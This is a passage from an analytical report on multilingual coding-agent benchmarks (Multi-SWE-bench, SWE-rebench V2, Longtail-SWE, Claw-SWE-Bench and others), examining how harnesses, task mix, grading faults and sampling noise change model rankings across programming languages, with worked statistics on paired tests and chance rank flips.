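- In some TypeScript projects, the list of files that MagentLess gives the model was too long for the model's context window, so the model could not even begin to locate the fault.
- In JavaScript, the parser that MagentLess uses to find functions missed some that were written in the language's looser styles.
- Some JavaScript repairs involved starting a development server, which the agents could not manage, and the attempt ended early or crashed.

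A fault of this sort changes the order only if it affects some models more than others, which is plausible. A model that compiles its fix before submitting leaves more compiled files than one that submits untested, so the C and C++ fault would have affected the more careful model more. The agents also ran only the last action when a model gave several at once, which led to premature submission in some Python tasks. This puts models that tend to give several actions at once at a disadvantage.

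The harness itself differed between languages. For Python, the team kept the original SWE-agent, without the shortening of long outputs that they had added for the other languages. As a result, o1 processed an average of 243,000 tokens (word fragments) per Python task and 33,000 per Java task. For GPT-4o, the figures were 167,000 and 51,000. The two Claude models processed about as much in Python as in Java. The difference in harness therefore changed how much text some models processed and not others, for reasons unrelated to their skill in either language. Its effect on the scores is unknown.

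Benchmarks still have such faults. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, they repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and many of the repairs were to the grading software. In Go, it tested the whole repository instead of the relevant packages, and sometimes ran out of memory or time. In JavaScript and TypeScript, it misread the output of a common testing tool and lost track of failures. In Python, it could start 128 processes for one small test file and crash. Another fault depended on what the model did, because the software could not install the hidden tests if an agent had sensibly updated a data file that those tests also changed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way.

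### Harness effects in newer models

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, argue that models can be compared only if the harness is fixed. A fixed harness is necessary but not enough. Each of the three columns of results in Multi-SWE-bench has a fixed harness, but the top model is not the same in all three.

Newer results are mixed on how large the effect still is. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 of their revised tasks. Across harnesses, GLM-5.3's score varied by only 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling resolved 91.6% of tasks in OpenCode and 84.1% in Pi. Inkling came last in every harness. GLM-5.3 ranked first in Pi and Kimi K3 ranked first in the other two, but both were so close to the maximum score that GLM-5.3's lead in Pi was about four tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in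 success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%.

The differences are larger in *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle constraints on their work in real repositories. GPT-5.3-Codex ranks first under the OpenCode harness, while GPT-5.4 ranks first under Cline. GPT-5.4-Mini scores 27.7 points lower under Cline than under OpenCode, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 10.5 points higher. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that no harness was consistently best across seven models. Switching harnesses helped some models and hurt others, although rerunning the same harness changed about as many outcomes as switching did. These results suggest that a harness often helps some models more than others.

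### When one project stands for a language

Even with a perfect harness, a model's JavaScript score depends on which JavaScript tasks are in the benchmark. In Multi-SWE-bench, 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks come from Svelte, a framework for building web pages. GitHub's command-line tool, cli/cli, supplies 397 of the 428 Go tasks, and the interface library material-ui supplies 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks. In C, 82 of the 128 tasks come from the compiler for the Pony programming language. The Java tasks are more varied, but half come from three related libraries for handling data.

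This concentration arises partly because old versions of a project are hard to get running. In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) started from about 50,000 suitable changes but could build working environments for only roughly 8% of them, even after 30 experts had fixed failed builds by hand. Most of the tasks therefore come from projects that build reliably and have long, tidy histories.

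The size of a typical fix can vary widely between projects in the same language. The average fix in material-ui changes 331 lines in 12 files, while in vuejs/core, the other sizeable TypeScript project, it changes 23 lines in two files. Zan and colleagues attribute the low TypeScript and JavaScript scores to features of the languages, such as asynchronous code. That may be right, but the difficulty of material-ui and Svelte could explain their data equally well. A second set of JavaScript tasks without Svelte would help distinguish the two explanations.

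The languages also differ in the share of tasks that are hard. The annotators estimated how long each issue would take a human developer, and the team classed tasks as easy (up to 15 minutes), medium (up to an hour) or hard (more than an hour). Of the JavaScript tasks, 68% are hard and only ten are easy, while 9% of the Python tasks are hard.

The published scores by difficulty allow a rough correction for the mix of tasks. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results under MopenHands, recalculated as if every language had Python's mix of 39% easy, 52% medium and 9% hard tasks.

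| | Hard tasks (%) | Actual score (%) | Score with Python's mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Java | 28 | 21.9 | 30.7 |
| C++ | 33 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| Rust | 20 | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| JavaScript | 68 | 5.1 | 15.9 |
| C | 34 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Go | 31 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| TypeScript | 29 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

JavaScript's score triples and overtakes Go's, though mainly because the model resolved three of those ten easy tasks. The average gap between Python and the other seven languages shrinks from 41 points to 37, so the difficulty mix, measured this way, accounts for about a tenth of the original gap.

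Comparing tasks of the same difficulty level is a crude correction, because two medium tasks can differ a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45% of medium tasks in Python and 8% in JavaScript. The size of the fix doesn't obviously explain the remaining gap, since fixes for these tasks average 14 lines in Python and 16 in JavaScript. The gap could reflect harnesses designed around Python, the particular projects, the models' training, or the languages themselves.

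The mix of bug fixes, new features and optimisations may also affect the ranking, but the published breakdown is not enough to tell. The three figures for each language add up to the overall resolved rate, so they show how much each type of task contributed to that rate, not how often the model succeeded at that type.

### What a mix needs to do to change the order

A larger share of hard tasks lowers every model's score, but that alone doesn't change the ranking. A model that leads on easy, medium and hard tasks stays ahead in any mix of the three. Changing the mix can reorder two models only if each does better than the other on some kind of task. Their order then depends on the share of each kind in the mix.

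The Python results under MSWE-agent show how the mix of tasks can affect the ranking. On easy tasks, o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 40.7% to 28.4%. On medium tasks it trailed slightly, 24.1% to 25.7%, and on hard tasks the two tied. With Python's actual mix, o1 led by four points. If the same Python tasks were weighted to match the JavaScript mix, which has hardly any easy ones, o1 would lose that lead, scoring 11.3% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 11.4%.

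But task difficulty does not explain every reversal. Under MagentLess, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still swap places between Python and Java when tasks are separated by difficulty. In Python, o3-mini leads on both easy tasks (67% to 59%) and medium ones (38% to 36%). In Java, it is far behind on both (15% to 52% and 5% to 23%), and neither model resolves any hard tasks. Changing the mix of easy and medium tasks therefore could not reverse the order in either language. o3-mini's Java deficit disappears in the other two harnesses, so a more likely explanation is how it worked with MagentLess on these Java projects.

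### The same exercises in two languages

Giving models the same tasks in each language removes differences in the task mix. In code repair, *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* comes closest to doing this. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on two pairs of matched sets.

The C and Java programs match more closely than the Java and Python ones. The C set has 297 faulty programs that students wrote for small assignments, and its Java counterpart has a translation of each that keeps the structure and the bug. For Java and Python, each set has 563 failed entries from the programming contest site AtCoder. Both sets cover the same contest problems, but different people wrote the entries, so the bugs differ. Each model got one worked example and up to 30 attempts per bug, and two of the researchers inspected the plausible patches by hand. The table counts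 the bugs that each model repaired correctly.

| | C exercises | Java exercises | Java contest | Python contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 135 | 125 | 127 | 121 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 72 | 68 | 75 | 79 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 59 | 51 | 50 | 46 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 16 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The order is the same in all four columns, and the scores hardly change with the language. Results varied much more on bugs from real projects, which are not matched across languages. DeepSeek-Coder repaired 17% and 22% of the bugs in two Java sets but 6% in a set of C and C++ projects. The study attributes that drop to models generalising poorly across languages, but all four models did slightly better in C than in Java on the matched bugs. One C++ bug that the study discusses is in a function of 166 lines, while the similar Java bug is in one of 51. Harder tasks are enough to explain much of the drop.

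StarCoder and CodeLlama also changed places between the unmatched sets. StarCoder was ahead on the Java projects, but CodeLlama repaired five of the C and C++ bugs and StarCoder repaired three. StarCoder was ahead again, 23 to 20, in the number of plausible patches.

Matching the tasks removes one reason for the ranking to change between languages, but the prompt can still change it. These four models are far apart in strength, which makes their order hard to change, yet one of the other prompts did so. When the prompt included an explanation of the bug written by DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder still beat CodeLlama on the Java contest bugs, 59 to 43, but lost to it on the Python ones, 51 to 60. The explanations were often wrong, perhaps in different ways in the two languages.

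### Claude Opus 5 in two harnesses

The harness can make a large difference in one language and little or none in another, as *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 29 large software systems in eight languages. The tasks go well beyond repair. Each starts from a proposal by the project's community for a planned change, and the developers' implementation changed about 5,500 lines on average. The team tested six models in five harnesses, except for two unavailable combinations.

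Claude Opus 5 resolved 8 of 25 Python tasks (32.0%) in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 2 (8.0%) in OpenCode. The order reversed in C and C++, where the model resolved none of the seven tasks in Claude Code and one (14.3%) in OpenCode. This reversal is weaker evidence than the Python difference because it rests on a single task.

The share of fail-to-pass tests that passed gives partial credit, so it is a little more informative. In Python, it was 78.5% in Claude Code and 51.7% in OpenCode. In C and C++, it was 59.4% in Claude Code and 65.4% in OpenCode. This is reasonable evidence that Claude Code does better in Python, but only weak evidence that OpenCode does better in C and C++.

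Claude Opus 5 still resolved the most tasks in every harness that ran it. For the four models tested in all five harnesses, the choice of model made about 2.6 times as much relative difference as the choice of harness. Some combinations of model and harness still worked badly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to produce a usable attempt on 49 of the 100 tasks in OpenCode, mostly because it ran out of time, but on none in mini-SWE-agent.

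Claude Opus 5 resolved 14 of the 100 tasks in Claude Code and 10 in OpenCode. Claude Code's lead came from the 25 Python tasks, of which the model resolved eight in Claude Code and two in OpenCode. On the 75 tasks in other languages, OpenCode led by eight to six. A benchmark with less Python might have ranked the two harnesses the other way round.

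## How current models rank in each language

Among models released since late 2025, a much stronger model almost always scores higher than a weaker one in every programming language, but models of similar strength often change order from one language to another. This can be checked with four sets of tasks whose 2026 results include each model's score in each language. The sets use different projects, harnesses and models, so only the order within each set is meaningful.

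### Five languages with 60 tasks each

*SWE-rebench V2*, a February 2026 paper from Nebius, tested seven models on 60 randomly chosen tasks in each of five languages. Each model attempted every task three times in the harness mini-SWE-agent, for a total of 180 attempts per model and language. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

| | Leader | Runner-up | Lead in attempts | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
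| Python | Claude Opus 4.5, 36.1 | GLM-4.7, 27.2 | 16 | 24.0 |
| JavaScript | Claude Opus 4.5, 26.7 | GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, 26.1 | 1 | 23.7 |
| Rust | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.9 | GLM-4.7, 24.4 | 8 | 21.1 |
| Go | GLM-4.7, 17.2 | MiniMax-M2.1, 15.6 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Scala | Claude Opus 4.5, 19.4 | GLM-4.7, 11.7 | 14 | 8.8 |

Scores vary much more between languages than the ranking of models does. The average score is 24% in Python and 9% in Scala, but Opus 4.5 leads clearly in both, and gpt-oss-120b comes last in all five languages. Spearman's rank correlation with the Python ranking, calculated from the published scores, is 0.98 for JavaScript, 0.94 for Scala, 0.86 for Go and 0.67 for Rust. Rust's is lowest partly because MiniMax-M2.1 falls from third in Python to sixth in Rust, though only two attempts separate it from the two models tied for third.

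Opus 4.5 leads in every language except Go. At pass@3, it takes the lead in Go but loses it in JavaScript, where MiniMax-M2.1 solves 21 of the 60 tasks and Opus 4.5 solves 19. The confidence intervals are far wider than these gaps, so this set provides no convincing evidence that the leader changes.

### Thirteen less-tested languages

*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) contains 202 issue-resolution tasks in 13 languages that other repository benchmarks mostly neglect. About two thirds of the tasks involve developing core features and about a quarter involve major bugs. The team, also at Nebius, tested nine configurations, each a model with a fixed reasoning setting, in a harness similar to SWE-agent, with three attempts per task. Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5%, GPT 6.1 Sol 78.4% and GPT 5.6 Sol 75.7%. The ranking varies much more between languages than in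 the five-language set.

| | Tasks | Leader, pass@1 (%) | Next best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clojure | 13 | Opus 5.5, 82.1 | GPT 6.1 Sol, 74.4 |
| Dart | 14 | GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 5.6 Luna, 81.0 | Opus 5.5, 71.4 |
| Elixir | 23 | GPT 6.1 Sol, 81.2 | Opus 5.5, 75.4 |
| Erlang | 12 | Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, 100 | GPT 5.6 Sol, 86.1 |
| F# | 16 | GPT 5.6 Sol, 81.3 | GPT 5.6 Luna, 68.8 |
| Haskell | 14 | GPT 6.1 Sol, 95.2 | Opus 5.5, 92.9 |
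| Julia | 27 | GPT 6.1 Sol, 93.8 | Opus 5.5, 86.4 |
| Kotlin | 12 | Opus 5.5, 77.8 | GPT 5.6 Sol, 72.2 |
| Lua | 13 | Opus 5.5, GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 5.6 Sol, 89.7 | GPT 5.6 Luna, 74.4 |
| OCaml | 13 | Opus 5.5, 84.6 | GPT 6.1 Sol and GPT 5.6 Luna, 76.9 |
| R | 14 | Kimi K3, 81.0 | Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, 78.6 |
| Scala | 18 | Opus 5.5, 87.0 | GPT 5.6 Luna, 70.4 |
| Swift | 13 | Opus 5.5, GPT 5.6 Sol and GPT 5.6 Luna, 69.2 | GPT 6.1 Sol, 64.1 |

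Opus 5.5 leads alone in four languages and shares the lead in three. Most margins are small. Kimi K3 leads in R by one attempt out of 42, and GPT 6.1 Sol leads in Haskell by the same margin. Scala is the only language where the leader is more than six attempts ahead.

Upgrading to a newer model did not help in every language. GPT 6.1 Sol beats GPT 5.6 Sol by 2.6 points overall, but it is ahead in only seven of the 13 languages, behind in four and level in two. It leads the older model 74% to 51% in Clojure but trails it 62% to 81% in Dart and 63% to 81% in F#. Qwen 3.8 27B beats Qwen 3.6 27B by 26 points overall and by at least 19 points in every language.

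### What choosing tasks with Qwen may distort

Dobrovolskii and colleagues also used Qwen 3.8 to select tasks for the benchmark. They wanted hard tasks, so they ran the model three times on each candidate and discarded those it solved every time. If that would have left a language with fewer than 15 tasks, they kept enough of the easy ones to reach 15, choosing those Qwen had worked on longest. Later quality checks removed some of the selected tasks, so several languages now have fewer than 15.

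This selection puts Qwen 3.8 at a disadvantage because the benchmark leaves out many of the tasks it can easily solve. Its published scores come from three new attempts, so they don't include unlucky failures from the selection runs, but the easy tasks are still missing. GLM-5.3-Flash is only 5.4 points ahead of Qwen 3.8 overall, and an unfiltered set could well reverse their order. Qwen 3.8's lead over Qwen 3.6 is more reliable, because the selection should have hurt the newer model more.

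The bias also varies by language, because the 15-task minimum let easy tasks back in where there were few candidates. Qwen 3.8 scores 69% in R, level with GPT 5.6 Luna, which beats it by 29 points overall. Qwen's high score in R may be due to the weaker filtering of R tasks rather than to any particular skill in the language.

The selection's effect on the leading models is less clear. It removes easy tasks for them too, and it would hurt a model that fails on the same tasks as Qwen more than one with different weaknesses. Several leading models also helped build the benchmark, and a model may do better on a task whose wording it has influenced. GPT 5.6 Sol, GPT 5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 attempted or judged tasks while the team was revising them, and Opus 5.5 helped with a later round of corrections. Of the top five configurations, only GPT 6.1 Sol had no listed role, so skill may not fully explain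 why it scored 3 points below Opus 5.5.

For 63 tasks, the team corrected only the tests and rescored the same patches. Opus 5.5 rose from 29% to 67%, and Qwen 3.8 from 15% to 31%. The gap between them grew from 14 points to 36 because the old tests had rejected many good patches, and the stronger model had written more of them.

Bad tests can therefore make models look closer than they are, and this may have happened in the earlier five-language set. Dobrovolskii and colleagues used the earlier procedure to build 364 tasks in the 13 new languages, and GPT 5.6 Luna found a fault in 90% of them. That figure is probably too high, because in a check against human reviewers, the full panel of three judging models rejected half of the acceptable tasks. But *SWE-rebench V2* also reports that flawed tasks lower scores. Five of the models it tested solved 14% to 28% of a sample of clean tasks at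 the first attempt, and at most 6% of a similar sample with known problems. On the clean sample, GLM-4.7 solved 28% and Opus 4.5 solved 22%.

### Close rivals on SWE-bench Multilingual

The most recent comparison of many models on SWE-bench Multilingual is *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026). Zheng, Han and colleagues ran 11 models once each on the benchmark's 300 tasks and 50 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. GPT 5.5 resolved 273 of the 350 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 270. The number of tasks in each language comes from *SWE-Trail* (2026), which uses the same 300 Multilingual tasks.

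| | Tasks | Leader, resolved rate (%) | Lead in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 43 | GPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and MiMo-v2.6-flash, 86.0 | 2 |
| Go | 42 | MiMo-v2.6-flash, 64.3 | 1 |
| Rust | 43 | GPT 5.5, 93.0 | 2 |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 43 | Opus 4.7, 81.4 | 1 |
| C and C++ | 42 | GPT 5.5, 81.0 | 1 |
| Ruby | 44 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 72.7 | 1 |
| PHP | 43 | Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 76.7 | 1 |
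| Python | 50 | Opus 4.7, 82.0 | 2 |

Four models lead or tie for the lead in at least one language group. The largest lead is in C and C++, where GPT 5.5 resolves four more tasks than Opus 4.7. In the other groups, no model leads by more than two tasks. Seed 2.0-mini ranks last in every group, tied with Qwen 3.6-flash in Java.

Zheng and colleagues also found a fault that could produce false differences between languages. Each task gives the agent a copy of the project as it stood before the fix. In the languages other than Python, the copies still contained the project's later history, so an agent could look up the developers' fix. The software that prepared the Python copies had removed this history. When the team removed it everywhere, none of the eight models they compared did better on the 300 tasks, but some lost much more than others. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi K2.6 lost 5 and Qwen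 3.6-flash lost 2.

The faulty copies would have inflated Opus 4.7's score outside Python by 8 points and Qwen's by only 2. The test environment alone would have created this model-by-language interaction. The table's scores come from the cleaned copies, but earlier results on SWE-bench Multilingual may include the error.

No comparable ranking of 2026 models by language seems to exist for SWE-PolyBench, a 2025 benchmark with tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

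### Debugging from logs

*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) tested repair in a setting closer to a live service. Its 100 "observability" tasks come from real GitHub issues, but the model also has to work out what went wrong from program logs and developers' chat messages. Each of 11 models attempted every task three times, with a one-hour time limit, in a simple harness that let it run commands, edit files and query the logs. Claude Opus 4.6 leads overall with 31.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 26.7%.

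| | Tasks | Leader, pass@1 (%) | Next best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25 | Opus 4.6, 45.3 | Cognition SWE-1.6 Preview, 40.0 |
| Go | 30 | Opus 4.5, 36.7 | Opus 4.6, 30.0 |
| TypeScript | 25 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18.7 | Opus 4.6, 16.0 |
| C++ | 10 | Opus 4.6, 43.3 | Opus 4.5, 30.0 |
| Java | 10 | Opus 4.6, 30.0 | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, 16.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro leads in TypeScript by two attempts out of 75. The leads in C++ and Java are larger as percentages, but each is only four attempts out of 30. Most of the changes in rank between languages are among seven mid-ranked models with overall scores between 18.7% and 21.3%. Cognition SWE-1.6 Preview, for example, is second in Python and tied for second-last in TypeScript.

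The average score falls from 27% in Python to 10% in Java. Kottamasu and colleagues suggest that Python suits a model that learns by trial and error, because imperfect code still runs and shows what is wrong. But the Java tasks all concern one platform, Halo, which uses an unusual programming style, so the low score may be due more to Halo than to Java. The suggestion also fits poorly with the results of SWE-bench Multilingual, where most models do best in Rust or Java, whose compilers reject many errors before the program runs.

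Go's rank among languages also depends on the benchmark. Go is the hardest language for all 11 models on SWE-bench Multilingual. *SWE-Trail* reports the same for three variants of one agent, which resolved 34% to 37% of the Go tasks and more than 55% in every other language. But in the log-based tasks, Go has the second-highest average of the five languages. A low Go score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models are bad at Go.

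In an older example, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in SWE-agent on 731 tasks from 11 projects. Most models did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript, where resolved rates ranged from almost zero to over 30%. The strongest models were fairly consistent across languages, while weaker ones resolved almost no tasks in some projects. Results also varied by project, so language doesn't fully explain the differences. In some projects every model resolved less than 10% of tasks, while in others certain models resolved more than 50%.

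The language comparison came from runs with a limit of $2 per task, and the limit affected the ranking. With the limit, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of all tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6%. In the main runs, without the limit, Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead, by 42.7% to 41.8%. A ranking by language from the limited runs would therefore have partly reflected how cheaply each model solves tasks. The 2026 revision changed most of the tasks, so the old breakdown is mainly of historical interest. The revised tasks are too easy to separate the leading models by language.

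### Building software in many languages

Some of the newest multilingual tests do not involve repair. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) removed working code from selected functions in real projects and asked models to restore the behaviour from a written description. It tested 12 models in three harnesses, with 100 tasks in each of six languages. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks in Go, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and GPT-5.5 completed the most in Java and Kotlin. Overall, Opus 4.8 completed 37.8% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 33.7%. The leading model can therefore differ between languages even with 100 tasks in each, although 100 is still not many for separating models this close.

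The result also depends on whether unfinished work counts. Yu and colleagues calculated a second score that gives credit for each part of the missing code that works. GPT-5.5 leads on that score overall, by 59.7% to 51.3%. In Java, GPT-5.5 completes more tasks, but Opus 4.8 has the higher partial-credit score.

OpenAI introduced MultiLangBench in October 2026 in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. The benchmark is for languages such as COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic, which have little public code for models to learn from. The model has to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages, compatible with SQLite, a widely used small database. GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average, according to *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026).

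Giving models the same job in every language avoids the differences in task mix that make repair benchmarks hard to compare. But the job is very different from repair. The model starts with an empty project, so it doesn't have to understand someone else's code, find a fault or avoid breaking features that already work. The scoring is also more lenient. An engine that fails one test in twenty would score 95%, while an issue-resolution benchmark gives no credit for a patch that fails even one required test.

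The result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can write working programs in little-used languages, which is necessary for repairing them. But it doesn't show which model repairs such programs best, and an average over 20 languages would not show whether another model did better in a few of them.

### How large a lead has to be

The four repair sets with full results can show how large an overall lead must be before it holds in individual languages. For each pair of models in a set, the table below relates the gap between their overall scores to the number of languages in which the weaker model is ahead. The counts of these reversals come from the published scores and exclude ties.

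| Overall gap | Longtail-SWE | Claw-SWE-Bench | SWE-rebench V2 | APEX-SWE | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 26 of 117 | 40 of 248 | 9 of 90 | 44 of 145 | 119 of 600 (20%) |
| 10 to 20 points | 11 of 104 | 0 of 144 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 105 | 13 of 368 (4%) |
| Over 20 points | 1 of 247 | 0 of 48 | no pairs | 0 of 20 | 1 of 315 (0.3%) |

The pattern holds in all four sets. When models are less than 10 points apart, the weaker one is ahead in about one language in five. When they are more than 20 points apart, this happens only once, in Kotlin, where DeepSeek V4 Flash beats GPT 6.1 Sol by one attempt out of 36.

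Some of this regularity follows from the scoring, because a model's overall score combines its scores in each language. The comparisons also overlap, since each model appears in many pairs. Small samples can produce reversals by chance, which probably explains part of the difference between Longtail-SWE, with 12 to 27 tasks per language, and Claw-SWE-Bench, with at least 42. The counts therefore describe only these sets, not how often reversals occur in general.

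Whether a model leads in every language depends on the size of its overall lead, not on whether it is from a newer generation. In the log-based tasks, Kimi K2.5 beats the older Kimi K2 Instruct by 16 points overall and is ahead in all five languages, just as Qwen 3.8 was ahead of Qwen 3.6 in all 13. But Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by only 5 points, and the older model wins in Go. The two Sol models are even closer, and their order changes repeatedly from one language to another.

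A model that is really strong in one language should also do well in that language on different tasks. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 allow a direct check because both were tested on SWE-rebench V2 and APEX-SWE. The table gives their pass@1 scores in per cent for the two languages that both sets cover.

| | Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Opus 4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SWE-rebench V2 | 36.1 | 23.3 | 12.8 |
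| Go, SWE-rebench V2 | 15.0 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Python, APEX-SWE | 32.0 | 34.7 | −2.7 |
| Go, APEX-SWE | 36.7 | 21.1 | 15.6 |

Opus 4.5's advantage over DeepSeek V3.2 appears to be in Python on the first set and in Go on the second. The two sets also differ in harness and kind of task, so the results do not rule out that either model is consistently stronger in one language, but they do show that a single benchmark can establish little about this.

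Scala is the best candidate in these data for a language in which one family of models is unusually strong. Opus 4.5 leads in Scala by 8 points in SWE-rebench V2, and Opus 5.5 leads by 17 in Longtail-SWE. Opus 5.5 is 20 points ahead of GPT 6.1 Sol on Longtail-SWE's Scala tasks, but only 3 points ahead overall. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because the same company built both benchmarks using much of the same procedure.

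## How many rank flips chance alone would produce

Many of the rank flips in published results could be due to sampling noise. When two models are a few points apart and a benchmark has 60 tasks per language, the better model will usually score lower in at least one language, even if its real advantage is the same in all of them. A few interactions between model and language are too large to be due to chance, but the clearest of them also depend on the harness.

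### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models that attempt the same benchmark face the same mix of easy and hopelessly hard tasks. A paired test compares them task by task, so differences in difficulty that affect both models cancel out. If each model had its own set of tasks, one might lead only because its tasks were easier.

For pass-or-fail results on n tasks, let b be the number of tasks that only model A resolves and c the number that only model B resolves. A's lead is (b − c)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

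SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

When two models are closely matched, the subtracted term is small and the standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. This is the pass-or-fail version of the paired formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing language models.

McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such data, uses only the tasks on which the two models disagree. It gives the probability that fair coin tosses would divide those tasks at least as unevenly. If the models disagree on 12 of 60 tasks, the probability is 15% for a 9–3 split and 4% for a 10–2 split. Only the 10–2 split, a lead of 13 percentage points, meets the usual 5% standard.

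An unpaired test would need even more data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated that, for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, a paired test would typically need less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

Pairing requires each model's result on every task, but many papers report only averages. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb for such cases, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The standard error of the difference between two similar models is usually close to that of one model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. At a success rate of 25% on 60 tasks, this gives 5.6 percentage points.

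### Why more attempts do not replace more tasks

A score can be wrong because the model was lucky on a given attempt, which Wang calls prediction noise, or because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit the model, which Wang calls data noise. Repeated attempts average away prediction noise but don't reduce data noise. A thousand attempts at one Go task would measure the model's success rate on that task precisely, but would show almost nothing about how well it repairs Go code in general.

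Miller expresses this in a formula for the variance (the squared standard error) of the difference between two models:

variance = (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the models' true gap varies from task to task, the two σ² terms measure how much each model's result varies between attempts at the same task, and K is the number of attempts per task. Adding tasks reduces the error from all three terms, whereas extra attempts only help with the σ² terms. In Miller's example with 198 tasks, going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 6.6.

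Repeats are often worthwhile, because Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, averaging results over five successive checkpoints raised the lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Both models started from the same checkpoint, so largely the same tasks were probably easy for both.

Repeating the same tasks sometimes barely reduces a score's standard error. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Opus 4.5 resolved 22 of the 60 Python tasks at least once in three attempts, and its scores imply that it resolved 21 of those every time. The standard error of its score is 6.2 points, the same as for a single attempt. Treating the 180 attempts as separate tasks would wrongly give 3.6 points.

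### A five-point lead in five languages

An example with two invented models shows how easily chance produces flips. There are five languages, each with its own 60 tasks, and each model attempts each task once. On 20% of tasks, one model succeeds and the other fails. Model A's true success rate is 5 points higher than model B's in every language, so any flip is due to chance.

Suppose model A's true repair rate is 5 points higher than model B's in each of five languages. If the two models get different results on 12 of the 60 tasks in a language, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √12/60 = 0.058, or 5.8 points. A's true lead is then 0.87 standard errors, so A appears worse than B in a given language about 19% of the time. The chance that A appears worse in at least one of the five languages is 1 − 0.807⁵, or about 66%.

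These figures come from the normal curve, which in effect counts a tie as half a loss. If we count whole tasks instead, A is strictly behind about 15% of the time and tied about 8% of the time, and the chance of at least one strict reversal is about 57%.

Detecting the 5-point gap would take (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20/0.05², or roughly 630, tasks in each language. This assumes the usual target of 80% power, which means an 80% chance that a real gap of that size will be significant at the 5% level. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. Longtail-SWE typically has 14 tasks per language, and SWE-bench Multilingual typically has 43.

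| Tasks per language | Standard error (points) | A appears worse in a given language | A appears worse in at least one of five | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12.0 | 34% | 87% | 33.5 |
| 43 | 6.8 | 23% | 73% | 19.1 |
| 60 | 5.8 | 19% | 66% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 13% | 51% | 12.5 |
| 250 | 2.8 | 4% | 18% | 7.9 |
| 630 | 1.8 | 0.3% | 1% | 5.0 |

The result depends on how often the models disagree. Wang's rule implies that models that resolve a quarter of the tasks disagree on about 19% of them, which is close to the rate in the example. Strong models can agree more often. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that neighbouring entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified typically disagree on 61 of 500 tasks, or 12%. At that rate, 60 tasks would give the same error as 100 in the table, and A would still appear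 worse in at least one language about half the time.

The table also treats tasks as independent, which understates the uncertainty when many come from the same project. A model that handles one project's build system well may do better on all of that project's tasks. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. Nearly all the Go tasks in Multi-SWE-bench come from one project, so they are weaker evidence about Go than the same number of independent tasks would be.

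### When a win and a loss make a flip

Suppose that A leads B by 12 points in Python and trails by 1 point in Go, each with a standard error of 5.8. Both results are compatible with a true lead of 5.5 points in each language, since each is only about 1.1 standard errors from that value. So they don't establish that A's advantage is specific to Python, even though the Python lead is statistically significant and the Go deficit isn't.

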